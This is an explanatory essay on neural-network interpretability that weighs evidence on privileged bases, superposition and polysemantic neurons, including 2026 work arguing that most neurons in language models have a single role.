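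We can also compare what a neuron reads with what it writes. Suppose w_gate responds when the next word is likely to be a verb, and w_in and w_out both point in the direction for the word "review". When a verb is likely and the model's internal state already points partly towards "review", the neuron strengthens that direction. If w_out pointed the opposite way, the neuron would weaken it. Gerstner and Schütze measured the angle between w_in and w_out in 12 models and found that neurons in the early and middle layers tend to strengthen what they detect, while those in later layers tend more towards weakening it.

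This is useful to know about MLP blocks, but it is poor evidence that the neuron axes are special. If we multiply each neuron's w_in by its w_out and sum the results over a layer, the total stays the same when we rotate the layer, so the tendency to strengthen or weaken could belong to the layer as a whole.

### Neurons against random directions

If neurons are just one set of axes among many, random mixtures of neurons should look as meaningful as neurons do. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this result in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. From images that a network had not trained on, they picked the ones that most activated a given neuron, then the ones that scored highest along a random direction in the same layer. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one neuron's top images shared a round stroke near the bottom, and one random direction's top images shared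 a loop at the lower left. The results were similar for photographs in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole, not in the individual units.

The experiment is weak evidence. Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and gave no score. There are only ten digits, so images from the far end of almost any direction would probably have something in common. Several of the sets, for neurons and random directions alike, consist almost entirely of 2s or 5s. Szegedy and colleagues also acknowledged that this kind of analysis doesn't explain how the network behaves on other inputs.

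Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgement with a count. They assembled images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions, and marked the parts of each image where it does. They then scored the match between the marked area M and the area L that people had labelled with a concept:

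score = (area in both M and L) / (area in either M or L)

A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts its neurons detected.

Bau and colleagues applied this to a layer of 256 neurons in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. When they rotated the layer's axes at random, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotation destroyed no information, since a later layer could undo it and classify every image as before. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the test on two other AlexNets, one trained on a different collection of places and one on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects. The number of concepts with a detector fell significantly in both.

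A threshold of 0.04 is low, and a neuron that detects something outside the 1,197 concepts is not counted. But the test used the same threshold and list for the neurons and the rotated directions. Bau and colleagues also had people check the labels. Among the neurons in this layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by humans.

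Both results could be correct. A random direction's top ten images may well look alike even if the direction doesn't match any particular concept across thousands of images. The second test is much more informative about whether neurons are special, and it shows that they are in these networks.

Random directions are a weak comparison, though. A random direction in a layer of 256 neurons mixes small amounts of nearly all of them, so if even some neurons detect one thing each, the mixture will usually be worse. The test shows that neurons are better than arbitrary directions, but not that they are the best directions. In the small tanh networks that Saha and colleagues studied, a deliberate search found axes that separated two tasks far more cleanly than the neurons did.

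### Special axes with no apparent purpose

The residual stream provides a check on this reasoning. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that the stream's axes are special, even though the arithmetic makes them arbitrary, apart from a small effect of one rescaling step. In a language model whose stream has 1,280 coordinates, between 20 and 60 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. If the model stored properties along arbitrary directions, each coordinate would typically contain only about 1/√1280, or 3 per cent, of the size of any one property, and no coordinate would stand out.

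Elhage and colleagues also used a more general measure called kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of each number's distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a bell curve, and a few extreme values push it much higher. If the axes were arbitrary, the numbers in the stream at one token position should roughly follow a bell curve. Their kurtosis was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

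These axes weren't necessary for the model to work. Elhage and colleagues took a version of the model without the effect of the rescaling step, rotated the stream, and adjusted all the weights to match. Its predictions barely changed. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and each block, which learned just as well and no longer had extreme values in the stream. By elimination, they suspected Adam, a common training procedure that sets the size of each weight's adjustments according to that weight's own history, and so treats each coordinate separately.

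Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same small language model twice on children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell curve's value. With a simpler procedure that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, it stayed near the bell curve's value throughout, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. The comparison is clean, though it covers only one small model.

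So training can make axes stand out even when the network's computation would work just as well with different ones. High kurtosis is a sign that the axes are special, but not a reason to expect each one to mean something.

### Before and after the last multiplication

An MLP block contains both kinds of axes, because its last multiplication converts the neurons' activations into the coordinates of the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, each block has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 output coordinates. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier work that compared neurons with learned features used the output coordinates in place of neurons. That was the wrong choice if the privileged basis matters.

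Arora and colleagues compared activations with output coordinates on four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement. They estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb form, kept the units with the largest contributions as a circuit, and fixed all the others at their average values. Then they measured how much of the preference remained. Circuits made of activations needed about a hundredth as many units as circuits made of output coordinates to preserve the same amount of it. The difference was also about a hundredfold in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google.

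The output consists of weighted sums of the activations, so it contains no information that the activations lack. Arora and colleagues suggest that the activations do better because they form a privileged basis. In line with this, the estimated contributions varied more among the activations than in the output, and more of the contributions were extreme, so a small number of units could account for most of the effect.

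The multiplication changes the number of axes as well as their directions, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of rotation. The difference in number probably doesn't explain the result, since spreading the same effect over more units would normally make circuits larger. A stricter test would rotate the activations and trace the circuits again. Still, a hundredfold difference is hard to dismiss, and it means results obtained with output coordinates shouldn't count against neurons.

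Other evidence suggests that most properties don't have their own neuron. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* examined the directions a sparse autoencoder had learned from a layer of neurons. Of these directions, 4 per cent were each explained well by a single neuron, and another 4 per cent by between two and ten neurons. The remaining 92 per cent were spread over many neurons, even though the neuron axes still stood out in a kurtosis test. A sparse autoencoder may not find the directions the network uses. But if these are even roughly right, most properties in that layer involve many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many properties.

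## Why do many neurons respond to unrelated things?

Many neurons fire for several things that seem unrelated. For example, neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Olah and colleagues found no sign that it was responding to something cats and cars have in common. Feature visualisation produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no shared shape behind them. Language models have similar neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

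Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated things polysemantic, and one that responds to only one thing monosemantic. Black and colleagues found no mention of polysemantic neurons in machine learning earlier than a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, although Geoffrey Hinton had discussed the possibility in 1981.

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on how finely we draw our categories. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if our categories are broad ones like mammals but polysemantic if they are species. InceptionV1 also has neurons that combine two earlier detectors, one for left-facing dog heads and one for right-facing dog heads, and "dog head" describes both triggers. It is much harder to think of a phrase that covers both Korean text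 and HTTP requests.

### One weight for 25 connections

Polysemantic neurons make it hard to read circuits from a network's weights. If one neuron detects wheels and a later one detects cars, a large positive weight between them is easy to interpret as meaning that wheels are evidence of a car. But if each neuron has five unrelated meanings, there are 25 possible links between a meaning of the first and a meaning of the second, and it is hard to tell from a single weight which of them the network uses.

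The weight might be large because just one of those links is useful. The other 24 would then be side effects that the rest of the network has to cancel out or tolerate. We can't tell from the weight which link is useful. The problem gets worse over longer paths, since a path through three such neurons has 125 possible combinations of meanings and only two weights. Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" polysemantic neurons into pure ones, or to train networks that don't have them. Knowing why these neurons form would help with either approach.

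### Storing two properties in one number

The most popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A layer with n neurons has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. If a network uses these, each property slightly disturbs the readings of the others. According to the hypothesis, this disturbance harms the network's performance less than leaving properties out would.

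Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea on very small networks whose properties they had made up themselves. The input x is a list of properties. Each is usually zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one property. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product with each of these directions, and b is a list of constants. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂, with more weight on the more important properties.

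The smallest interesting case has two properties and a single number to store them in. Let W = (1, −1) and b = 0. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the network's reconstructions are x̂₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x̂₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁):

| x₁ | x₂ | h | x̂₁ | x̂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one property is active, the network recovers both values exactly. When both are active, they partly or wholly cancel out, and in the last row the result is the same as if neither were active. But if each property is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both are active only 0.25 per cent of the time, so the network is right the other 99.75 per cent.

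The ReLU is essential because without it the network would output −0.8 for x₂ in the first row. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze this case for properties that are either 0 or 1. They show that multiplying h by a number and adding a constant explains at most half of the variance in either property, however rare the properties are.

### When sharing is worthwhile

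In the same simplified case, sharing is better than storing one property and dropping the other when each property is active less than half the time. Let p be the probability that each property is active. If the network stores the first and always answers 0 for the second, its expected squared error is p. If the two share, the network gets both wrong whenever both are active, so its expected squared error is 2p², which is less than p when p is less than one half. At 5 per cent, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without.

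The exact threshold isn't very meaningful, because it depends on what the network outputs for a dropped property and how much each property matters. A network that drops the second property could reduce its error by always outputting that property's average value instead of 0, and then sharing is better only when p is below one third. Or suppose the network still outputs 0, but errors on the second property count a tenth as much as errors on the first. Dropping it then gives a weighted error of 0.1p and sharing gives 1.1p², so sharing is better only when p is below about 9 per cent.

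Scherlis and colleagues analysed a different toy model in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022). In that model, as Shi and colleagues explain, properties share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. A yes-or-no property meets this condition only if it is present less than about 21 per cent of the time or more than about 79 per cent. Rarity favours sharing in all these calculations, but the required rarity differs between them.

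Trained toy networks roughly matched the arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues gave one network 20 properties of decreasing importance and five numbers to store them in. When the properties were usually active, the network represented only the five most important. As they made the properties rarer, it represented more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. In the smallest networks, a property switched abruptly between being left out, sharing a dimension and having its own.

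In this model h has no privileged basis, so none of this explains polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a version that applies ReLU to h, which gives h a privileged basis. With ten properties and five neurons, each neuron represented one property when the properties were common, and more neurons became polysemantic as the properties became rarer. Some networks had both kinds of neuron.

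In a further experiment, a network learned to calculate the absolute values of more inputs than it had neurons, so neurons can share computation as well as storage. The paper still cautions that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Cars among the dog detectors

The term superposition came from an observation in a real network, InceptionV1. One of its layers has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads its representation of cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping it in a single car neuron.

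This is good evidence against the simple explanation that the network never learned to tell dogs and cars apart, because it had a clean car detector and then mixed the result with something else. Olah and colleagues suggested that the mixing saves neurons for more important tasks and does little harm as long as dogs and cars rarely appear in the same place. But this is only one example, and they didn't show that the layer was short of neurons or that later layers recover the car signal accurately.

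Toy networks shared dimensions in a similar way. When Elhage and colleagues made some properties never occur together, the trained networks tended to represent those properties in overlapping directions, but gave properties that often occurred together separate dimensions where possible. In the language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Languages are natural candidates for sharing a neuron because a passage is usually in only one of them.

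### Looking for combinations of neurons

If a network spreads a property over a few polysemantic neurons, no single neuron should identify it reliably, but the right combination should. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for such combinations with sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a network's activations whether the input has some property, such as being in French. A *sparse* probe uses at most k neurons. With k = 1, the method finds the single neuron that best identifies the property, and raising k shows how much more information combinations of neurons contain.

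Gurnee and colleagues tested more than 100 properties in seven language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their best evidence for superposition came from 21 compound terms such as "social security", where the two words mean something different together than they do apart. They first checked whether any single neuron could distinguish the full term from cases where only one of the words appeared, and found many that did so almost perfectly.

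These neurons looked monosemantic until Gurnee and colleagues ran them on much more text and found that they also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron responded to "prime factors" and to part of the phrase "International Covenant", among many other things. Its strongest responses alone would have been misleading, because 16 of the top 20 in a sample of 10 billion tokens were to German words beginning with "Schönhe".

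Three neurons in the same layer all responded to the phrase "social security". Each also responded to other things, but these were mostly different for each neuron. When Gurnee and colleagues added the three activations together, the total was higher for "social security" than for almost anything else. So the neurons identified the phrase together, though none of them did so alone, as superposition predicts.

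Word pairs are especially suited to sharing neurons. Common phrases far outnumber neurons, and only one pair of words can have just ended at any position in a text, so the pairs are mutually exclusive, as in the toy examples where only one property is active at a time. If the hypothesis is right, early layers should rely on superposition most, because they join pieces of text into words and phrases.

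Gurnee and colleagues found large incoming weights combined with large negative constants in roughly the first quarter of the layers, as their idealised model of superposition predicts. This is weaker evidence of superposition than the combined neurons, because even a neuron dedicated to a single two-word phrase might need a large negative constant to keep it from activating when only one of the words is present.

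In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to be monosemantic. One fired on French text and another on code in the programming language Go. When they set a French neuron in the smallest model to zero, the model's prediction error on French text rose by 8 per cent, while its error on other text barely changed. Being in French or in Go is important for predicting text, and it applies to whole passages, so it occurs alongside many other properties. In the toy models, a property gets its own dimension under those conditions. Gurnee and colleagues added that it is extremely hard to prove that a neuron is monosemantic, since it might also respond to something too rare to appear in any sample.

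A probe that succeeds by using several neurons isn't always a sign of superposition. The same models have neurons for whether a person is alive, for the person's gender, and for particular sports. A probe for living female soccer players would need three of these, even if each had only one meaning. Olah (2023) calls this composition in *Distributed Representations*, and argues that it competes with superposition for the same space. Four neurons that are each either on or off have 16 possible patterns. They can represent four properties that occur in any combination, or up to 16 things that never occur together, but not both.

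To distinguish composition from superposition, researchers have to check what each neuron does by itself across a wide range of text. The "social security" neurons also fired on unrelated phrases, so composition explains them poorly.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is something we observe in neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. If a layer represents more properties than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one property. But neurons can also be polysemantic when the layer has enough of them to give each property its own.

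The simplest way for neurons to respond to unrelated things is for the network to represent properties along directions that are at right angles to each other but don't line up with its neurons. For example, if one neuron computes a + b and another computes a − b, both respond to a and b. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the angles between directions, not by how neurons respond. To confirm that a network works in this simpler way, researchers would have to find a rotation that gives every property its own axis. No such rotation exists if there are more properties than neurons.

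A neuron may also respond to unrelated things because a calculation needs them combined. For example, a network could multiply x by y using the identity (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. A neuron that helps calculate the first square would respond to both x and y, and might look polysemantic to anyone who didn't know what it was for. Researchers could support this kind of explanation by using the weights to show that later layers need x + y itself and don't have to separate x from y first.

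A neuron can also come to respond to unrelated properties by chance. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that this can happen even when a network has enough neurons to represent every property separately. The random weights at the start of training may happen to push two properties towards the same neuron. Random noise during training, or a penalty that favours fewer active neurons, can then keep them there. Retraining the network from several random starts could test this explanation. Groupings that arise by chance should change from run to run, whereas a shortage of neurons should lead to sharing in every run, especially between properties that rarely occur together.

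Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they tried to train language models without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out overlapping combinations of neurons, many neurons were still polysemantic.

Their explanation uses a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. Training a language model reduces a measure of error that equals the natural logarithm of the number of options when the model gives them equal probability. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next word with certainty in a quarter of cases and splits its probability equally between three words in the rest, so its average error is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and its error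 is ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower error even though it leaves A and B impossible to tell apart. In superposition, later layers can recover the separate properties, so one way to distinguish superposition from this kind of polysemanticity is to test whether anything in the layer separates A from B.

Finally, some inputs that look unrelated share a property that researchers weren't considering. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that a neuron that fires for both a money bank and a river bank may be responding to the word "bank". In all nine language models they tested (110 million to 70 billion parameters), neuron activations overlapped more for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning.

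They also looked at the neurons that a standard measure flags as polysemantic. Among pairs of inputs that activated these neurons, about 57 per cent shared a word form. That figure comes from sentences they had chosen for their ambiguous words, so it would probably be lower in ordinary text. Correcting for word form reclassified only about 10 per cent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, although Ait Hou and Hwa consider their correction conservative. Word form also can't explain a neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests. (In 2026, other researchers proposed single roles even for some of the classic cases.)

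These causes can all operate in the same network. The best evidence for superposition would be that a layer carries more properties than it has neurons, and that each property can be recovered accurately. Researchers can show this in a toy model because they specified the properties themselves. In a trained language model, they have to estimate what the properties are, usually with a sparse autoencoder. Barez and colleagues warn that such methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. A long list of learned features is therefore not enough to establish superposition.

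The "social security" neurons are hard to explain without superposition, and similar sharing is probably common in early layers, where there are so many useful phrases to represent. The cause is less certain for neurons such as 4e:55. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in any trained model is due to superposition.

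## Can a neuron that fires on unrelated inputs still have one role?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Chris Olah on the classic examples of polysemantic neurons, argued that he and Olah had misread those examples. He presented this as a working hypothesis about neural networks in general. The next month, his colleagues at the start-up Goodfire and two researchers at Anthropic published experiments on language models that point the same way. All of them think that a neuron can fire on inputs that look unrelated and still have one role, but they differ on what makes it one role.

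### Second thoughts about InceptionV1

The best-known polysemantic neuron is the one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Cammarata and Olah had found nothing in common between the two, but Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Drawn shapes are a good way to check this, as they were for the curve detectors. If the neuron detects Vs, a plain drawing of a V should activate it, and editing the V out of a picture of a car front should weaken its response. The neuron also responds to cat legs, which the explanation has to cover too.

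The second example is a circuit in which a car detector appeared to pass its signal to a group of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car signal in those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. He attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and composition, and says it was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second.

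If he is right, we lose one of the better pieces of evidence for superposition in a real network. The "social security" neurons in language models still look like superposition, because together they identify a phrase that none of them identifies alone. But we should ask the same question about them. Adding up three activations shows that the information is available. Finding later neurons that use the sum would be more convincing.

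Cammarata makes his largest claim about the last layer of InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons. He blames architectural faults that made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools that made the result look even worse. Since 2014, designers have found better ways to help deep layers learn. When he trained the network with these improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easily interpretable.

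Calling a neuron "easily interpretable" means judging that someone can see what it responds to, so a more lenient judge would get a higher figure from the same network. Bau and colleagues' test instead used a fixed threshold and a fixed list of concepts. Still, leniency alone probably can't explain a rise from almost none to almost all neurons being interpretable. Better tools don't seem to fully explain it either, because the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it today. He has put the improved network online, so anyone can browse its neurons and judge for themselves.

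Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This tests superposition more directly, since a smaller network should have to share its neurons more. In the toy models, a shortage of neurons led unrelated properties to share them. In Cammarata's small networks, neurons were broader but did not combine unrelated properties. For example, the small networks had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

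This result might not carry over to language models, though, because they may need to represent far more things than an image classifier does. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives some reasons to think it does. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. The need for it is much greater in the stream, because all the blocks share the stream and it usually has fewer coordinates than a single block has neurons. She also thinks that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worth it. Her claim is about well-trained networks near full capacity, because a network with room to spare doesn't need superposition anywhere.

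### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation: during training, a neuron starts responding to new inputs related to the ones it already responds to. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Training might make one neuron respond to different inputs because similar words are likely to follow them, even if the network has neurons to spare. Once a neuron responds to "diy", later layers can use its activation to predict words about tools and home repairs. Many of the same words are likely to follow "do it yourself", so a small adjustment that makes the neuron respond to that phrase as well will reduce the model's error.

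The two explanations differ in what we can learn from a neuron's list of triggers. Under superposition, triggers share a neuron mainly because they don't interfere with each other, and many other groupings would have worked almost as well, so we can infer almost nothing about the other triggers from one of them. Under recursive generalisation, each new trigger is close to one the neuron already had.

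Researchers can test this by saving copies of a network as it trains. The neuron should respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself", and each new trigger should be related to an earlier one. Cammarata says this pattern has held everywhere he has looked. When he retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they were starting to respond to inputs similar to the ones they already responded to.

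The order of events is important because short steps can connect almost anything. For example, a tennis ball can be linked to a wedding dress in two steps, by way of a ball gown. A researcher who sees only the finished neuron and looks for a story that links its triggers will usually find one. Even if the story is true, someone who sees this neuron fire still doesn't know whether the text contained "iy", "diy" or "do it yourself".

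Cammarata gives rough figures for one language model, Qwen3-32B, from preliminary audits. Its neurons can activate positively or negatively, and he counts each sign separately, as a "pole". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7 per cent have two related jobs. Researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

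Three years earlier, the results were much worse. Bricken and colleagues gave neurons in a one-layer model scores out of 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. But the models, tools and standards have all changed since then, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to each. Applying the new audit to the old models, or the old scoring to Qwen3-32B, could separate their effects.

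Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on choices, mainly how far to go into weak activations. Qwen's Titanic neuron also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with him. Another choice is whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated triggers were places where the next word was "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it used only the preceding text. In a smaller set he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 per cent of poles were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score matters much, and included one because early readers wanted a number.

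### Sorting firings by their causes and effects

Tigges and colleagues tried to define a neuron's role more precisely. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and focused more on what a neuron does in the network's computation than on whether the texts that activate it have similar meanings.

For a given firing, they trace which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used the result. Together these form a subcircuit. They then group similar subcircuits into what they call modes. Suppose a neuron fires on a passage about Denver and another about ski resorts in Aspen. If neurons for Colorado places drive it both times, and the same later neurons use its output, the two firings belong to one mode. If it also fires on a passage about a storm, with storm neurons driving it and different neurons using the output, that is a second mode. (Tigges and colleagues do describe a Colorado neuron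 with a rare mode for tornadoes, though the details here are made up.)

They found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of the causal effect. Neurons with more than one important mode had only a few. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their claim is more modest than the one in the title of Cammarata's essay.

These results are mostly about strong firings. According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their effect when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Even 3 per cent of 10 billion tokens is 300 million tokens, which is enough to include many different triggers. The mistake that Gurnee and colleagues warned about involved far fewer examples. A neuron's top 20 were nearly all German, which hid its many other triggers.

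The number of modes is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a method that sorts things into groups may return only a few groups for any input. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline. If random directions had as few modes as neurons, the small number would reflect the sorting method and be little evidence about neurons. But random directions are a weak baseline, as they were in Bau and colleagues' rotation test. Comparing neurons with directions chosen for having few modes would be a stricter test.

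If a neuron with several modes fires for both Colorado and tornadoes, later layers need some way to distinguish the two. Tigges and colleagues say that a neuron's modes differ in how it interacts with other parts of the network, so later layers may combine its activation with those of other neurons. Superposition also predicts that they do this. A short list of modes makes such a neuron easier to describe, but the unit that represents "tornado" could still be a combination of neurons.

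Another complication is that this model is a mixture of experts. Its MLP blocks divide most of their neurons into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few of these groups for each token. If the router sends mostly legal text to one expert, every neuron in that expert will fire mostly on legal text. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) checked this in two other mixture-of-experts models. Neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens that the router sent them, and almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead. Much of the selectivity in those two models therefore came from the sorting. This may not be true of the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, and Cammarata reports similar results for models without experts.

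### What the neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap looked at the other end of the neuron. They asked what its fixed output vector, w_out, does to the model's predictions.

They read the vectors with the J-lens (short for Jacobian lens), which other Anthropic researchers introduced earlier in 2026. It improves on an older method, the logit lens. As Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains, the logit lens sends the residual stream from a middle layer directly to the model's last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. This leaves out whatever the layers in between would have done.

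The J-lens takes those layers into account. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the calculation: nudge the stream at layer ℓ, record how the final layer moves in response, and average this over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix, J. Applied to a neuron's output vector, it gives

token scores = U J w_out

where U is the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores.

As a made-up example, suppose the stream has only two numbers. Let w_out be (1, 0), and suppose this nudge has become (0.5, 2) by the final layer. If the row of U for "John" is (0, 1) and the row for "Paris" is (1, −1), the J-lens scores are 2 for "John" and −1.5 for "Paris". The logit lens would apply U directly to (1, 0), giving 0 for "John" and 1 for "Paris". The neuron would then seem to promote "Paris", when it actually promotes "John".

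One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks badly polysemantic if judged by its inputs, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John at all. But its role is obvious from its output.

Such neurons appear to be normal. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This consistency comes partly from the design of the network, since a neuron's output vector, w_out, is the same on every input. But the design doesn't guarantee that the vector is readable. It could have pointed halfway between "John" and something about Korean grammar, leaving other neurons to cancel whichever half was wrong. We would expect roughly that if neurons shared unrelated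 properties on their output side. This test would miss a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, because it never adds both at once.

The second finding is that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this partly by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. Earlier researchers had reported that representations appear to shift between layers. Such a shift would matter because a vector that a neuron adds at layer 10 stays in the stream, where every later block can use it. If each layer used its own directions for concepts, the same vector might mean "John" at layer 12 and something else at layer 25, and the neuron wouldn't have one role even though its output never changes.

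*Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens* notes, however, that the J-lens can only name concepts that fit in a single token. This limit matters here because some of the best evidence for superposition comes from phrases such as "social security". The J-lens may also miss much of a model's activity. In a forum comment, Viswanath quotes the Anthropic researchers as saying that it accounts for "less than a tenth of the overall activity" inside Claude, and reports an experiment on a Llama model in which the rest also had effects. If the lens can't read part of a neuron's vector, that part could be unrelated to the part it can read.

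There is also some evidence that one neuron's weights can hold several concepts. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) compare a neuron's weights with every token in the vocabulary. They observe that neurons with one coherent concept have high kurtosis on this measure, meaning a few tokens score far from the rest. Their method separates the concepts in a neuron by rotating its weights to maximize kurtosis. This method would be of little use if nearly every neuron held just one concept. The two results may be compatible if most neurons add one strong concept and several faint ones.

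### Does this answer the old objection?

If each neuron had a single role, that would partly answer the original complaint that polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. A weight between two neurons with five meanings each has 25 possible interpretations. If each neuron still has five unrelated triggers but adds only one concept, the weight has five possible interpretations, because we know what the first neuron adds and only have to work out which of the second neuron's triggers it helps set off. A path through three neurons has 25 instead of 125.

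If Cammarata's estimates for Qwen3-32B are right, the situation is better still. If 3 per cent of poles remain unexplained and these are scattered at random, a path through ten neurons will avoid all of them about 74 per cent of the time.

To use a neuron as a detector, we need to know what makes it fire as well as what it outputs. The objection that it fires on unrelated inputs is as strong as ever here. Someone who used the "John" neuron as an alarm for password cracking would get a lot of false alarms from text about Bible study. Shone and Dunlap seem to accept this in practice. In the second part of their work, where they use neurons to detect harmful text, they choose the neurons by looking at the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and the J-lens.

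The methods can also give different answers for the same neuron. Judged by its output, the "John" neuron has one role. Tigges and colleagues' method also takes into account what drives a neuron, and different earlier neurons presumably drive this one for the Gospel and for the password program. That could count as one mode or two, depending on how the grouping weighs causes against effects.

### Who decides what is related?

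By now there are four ways for a neuron with a strange list of triggers to count as having one role:

| What the firings share | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A property of the inputs | A V shape in cats and cars | Plain Vs don't activate the neuron |
| A history in training | "iy", "diy", "do it yourself" | A trigger appears with no nearby trigger before it |
| A subcircuit | Several Colorado places | Separate sets of neurons drive the firings and use them |
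| An effect on the output | "John" for a Gospel and a program | The output vector promotes unrelated words |

Each of these four standards is reasonable, and a neuron can fail any one of them. The danger is in trying all four on the same neuron. If it fails on shared inputs, we can try a shared output, and if that fails we can look for a history. With enough attempts, even a neuron that was an arbitrary mixture would pass one of them. An audit is much more convincing if the researchers choose the standard before they see the neuron.

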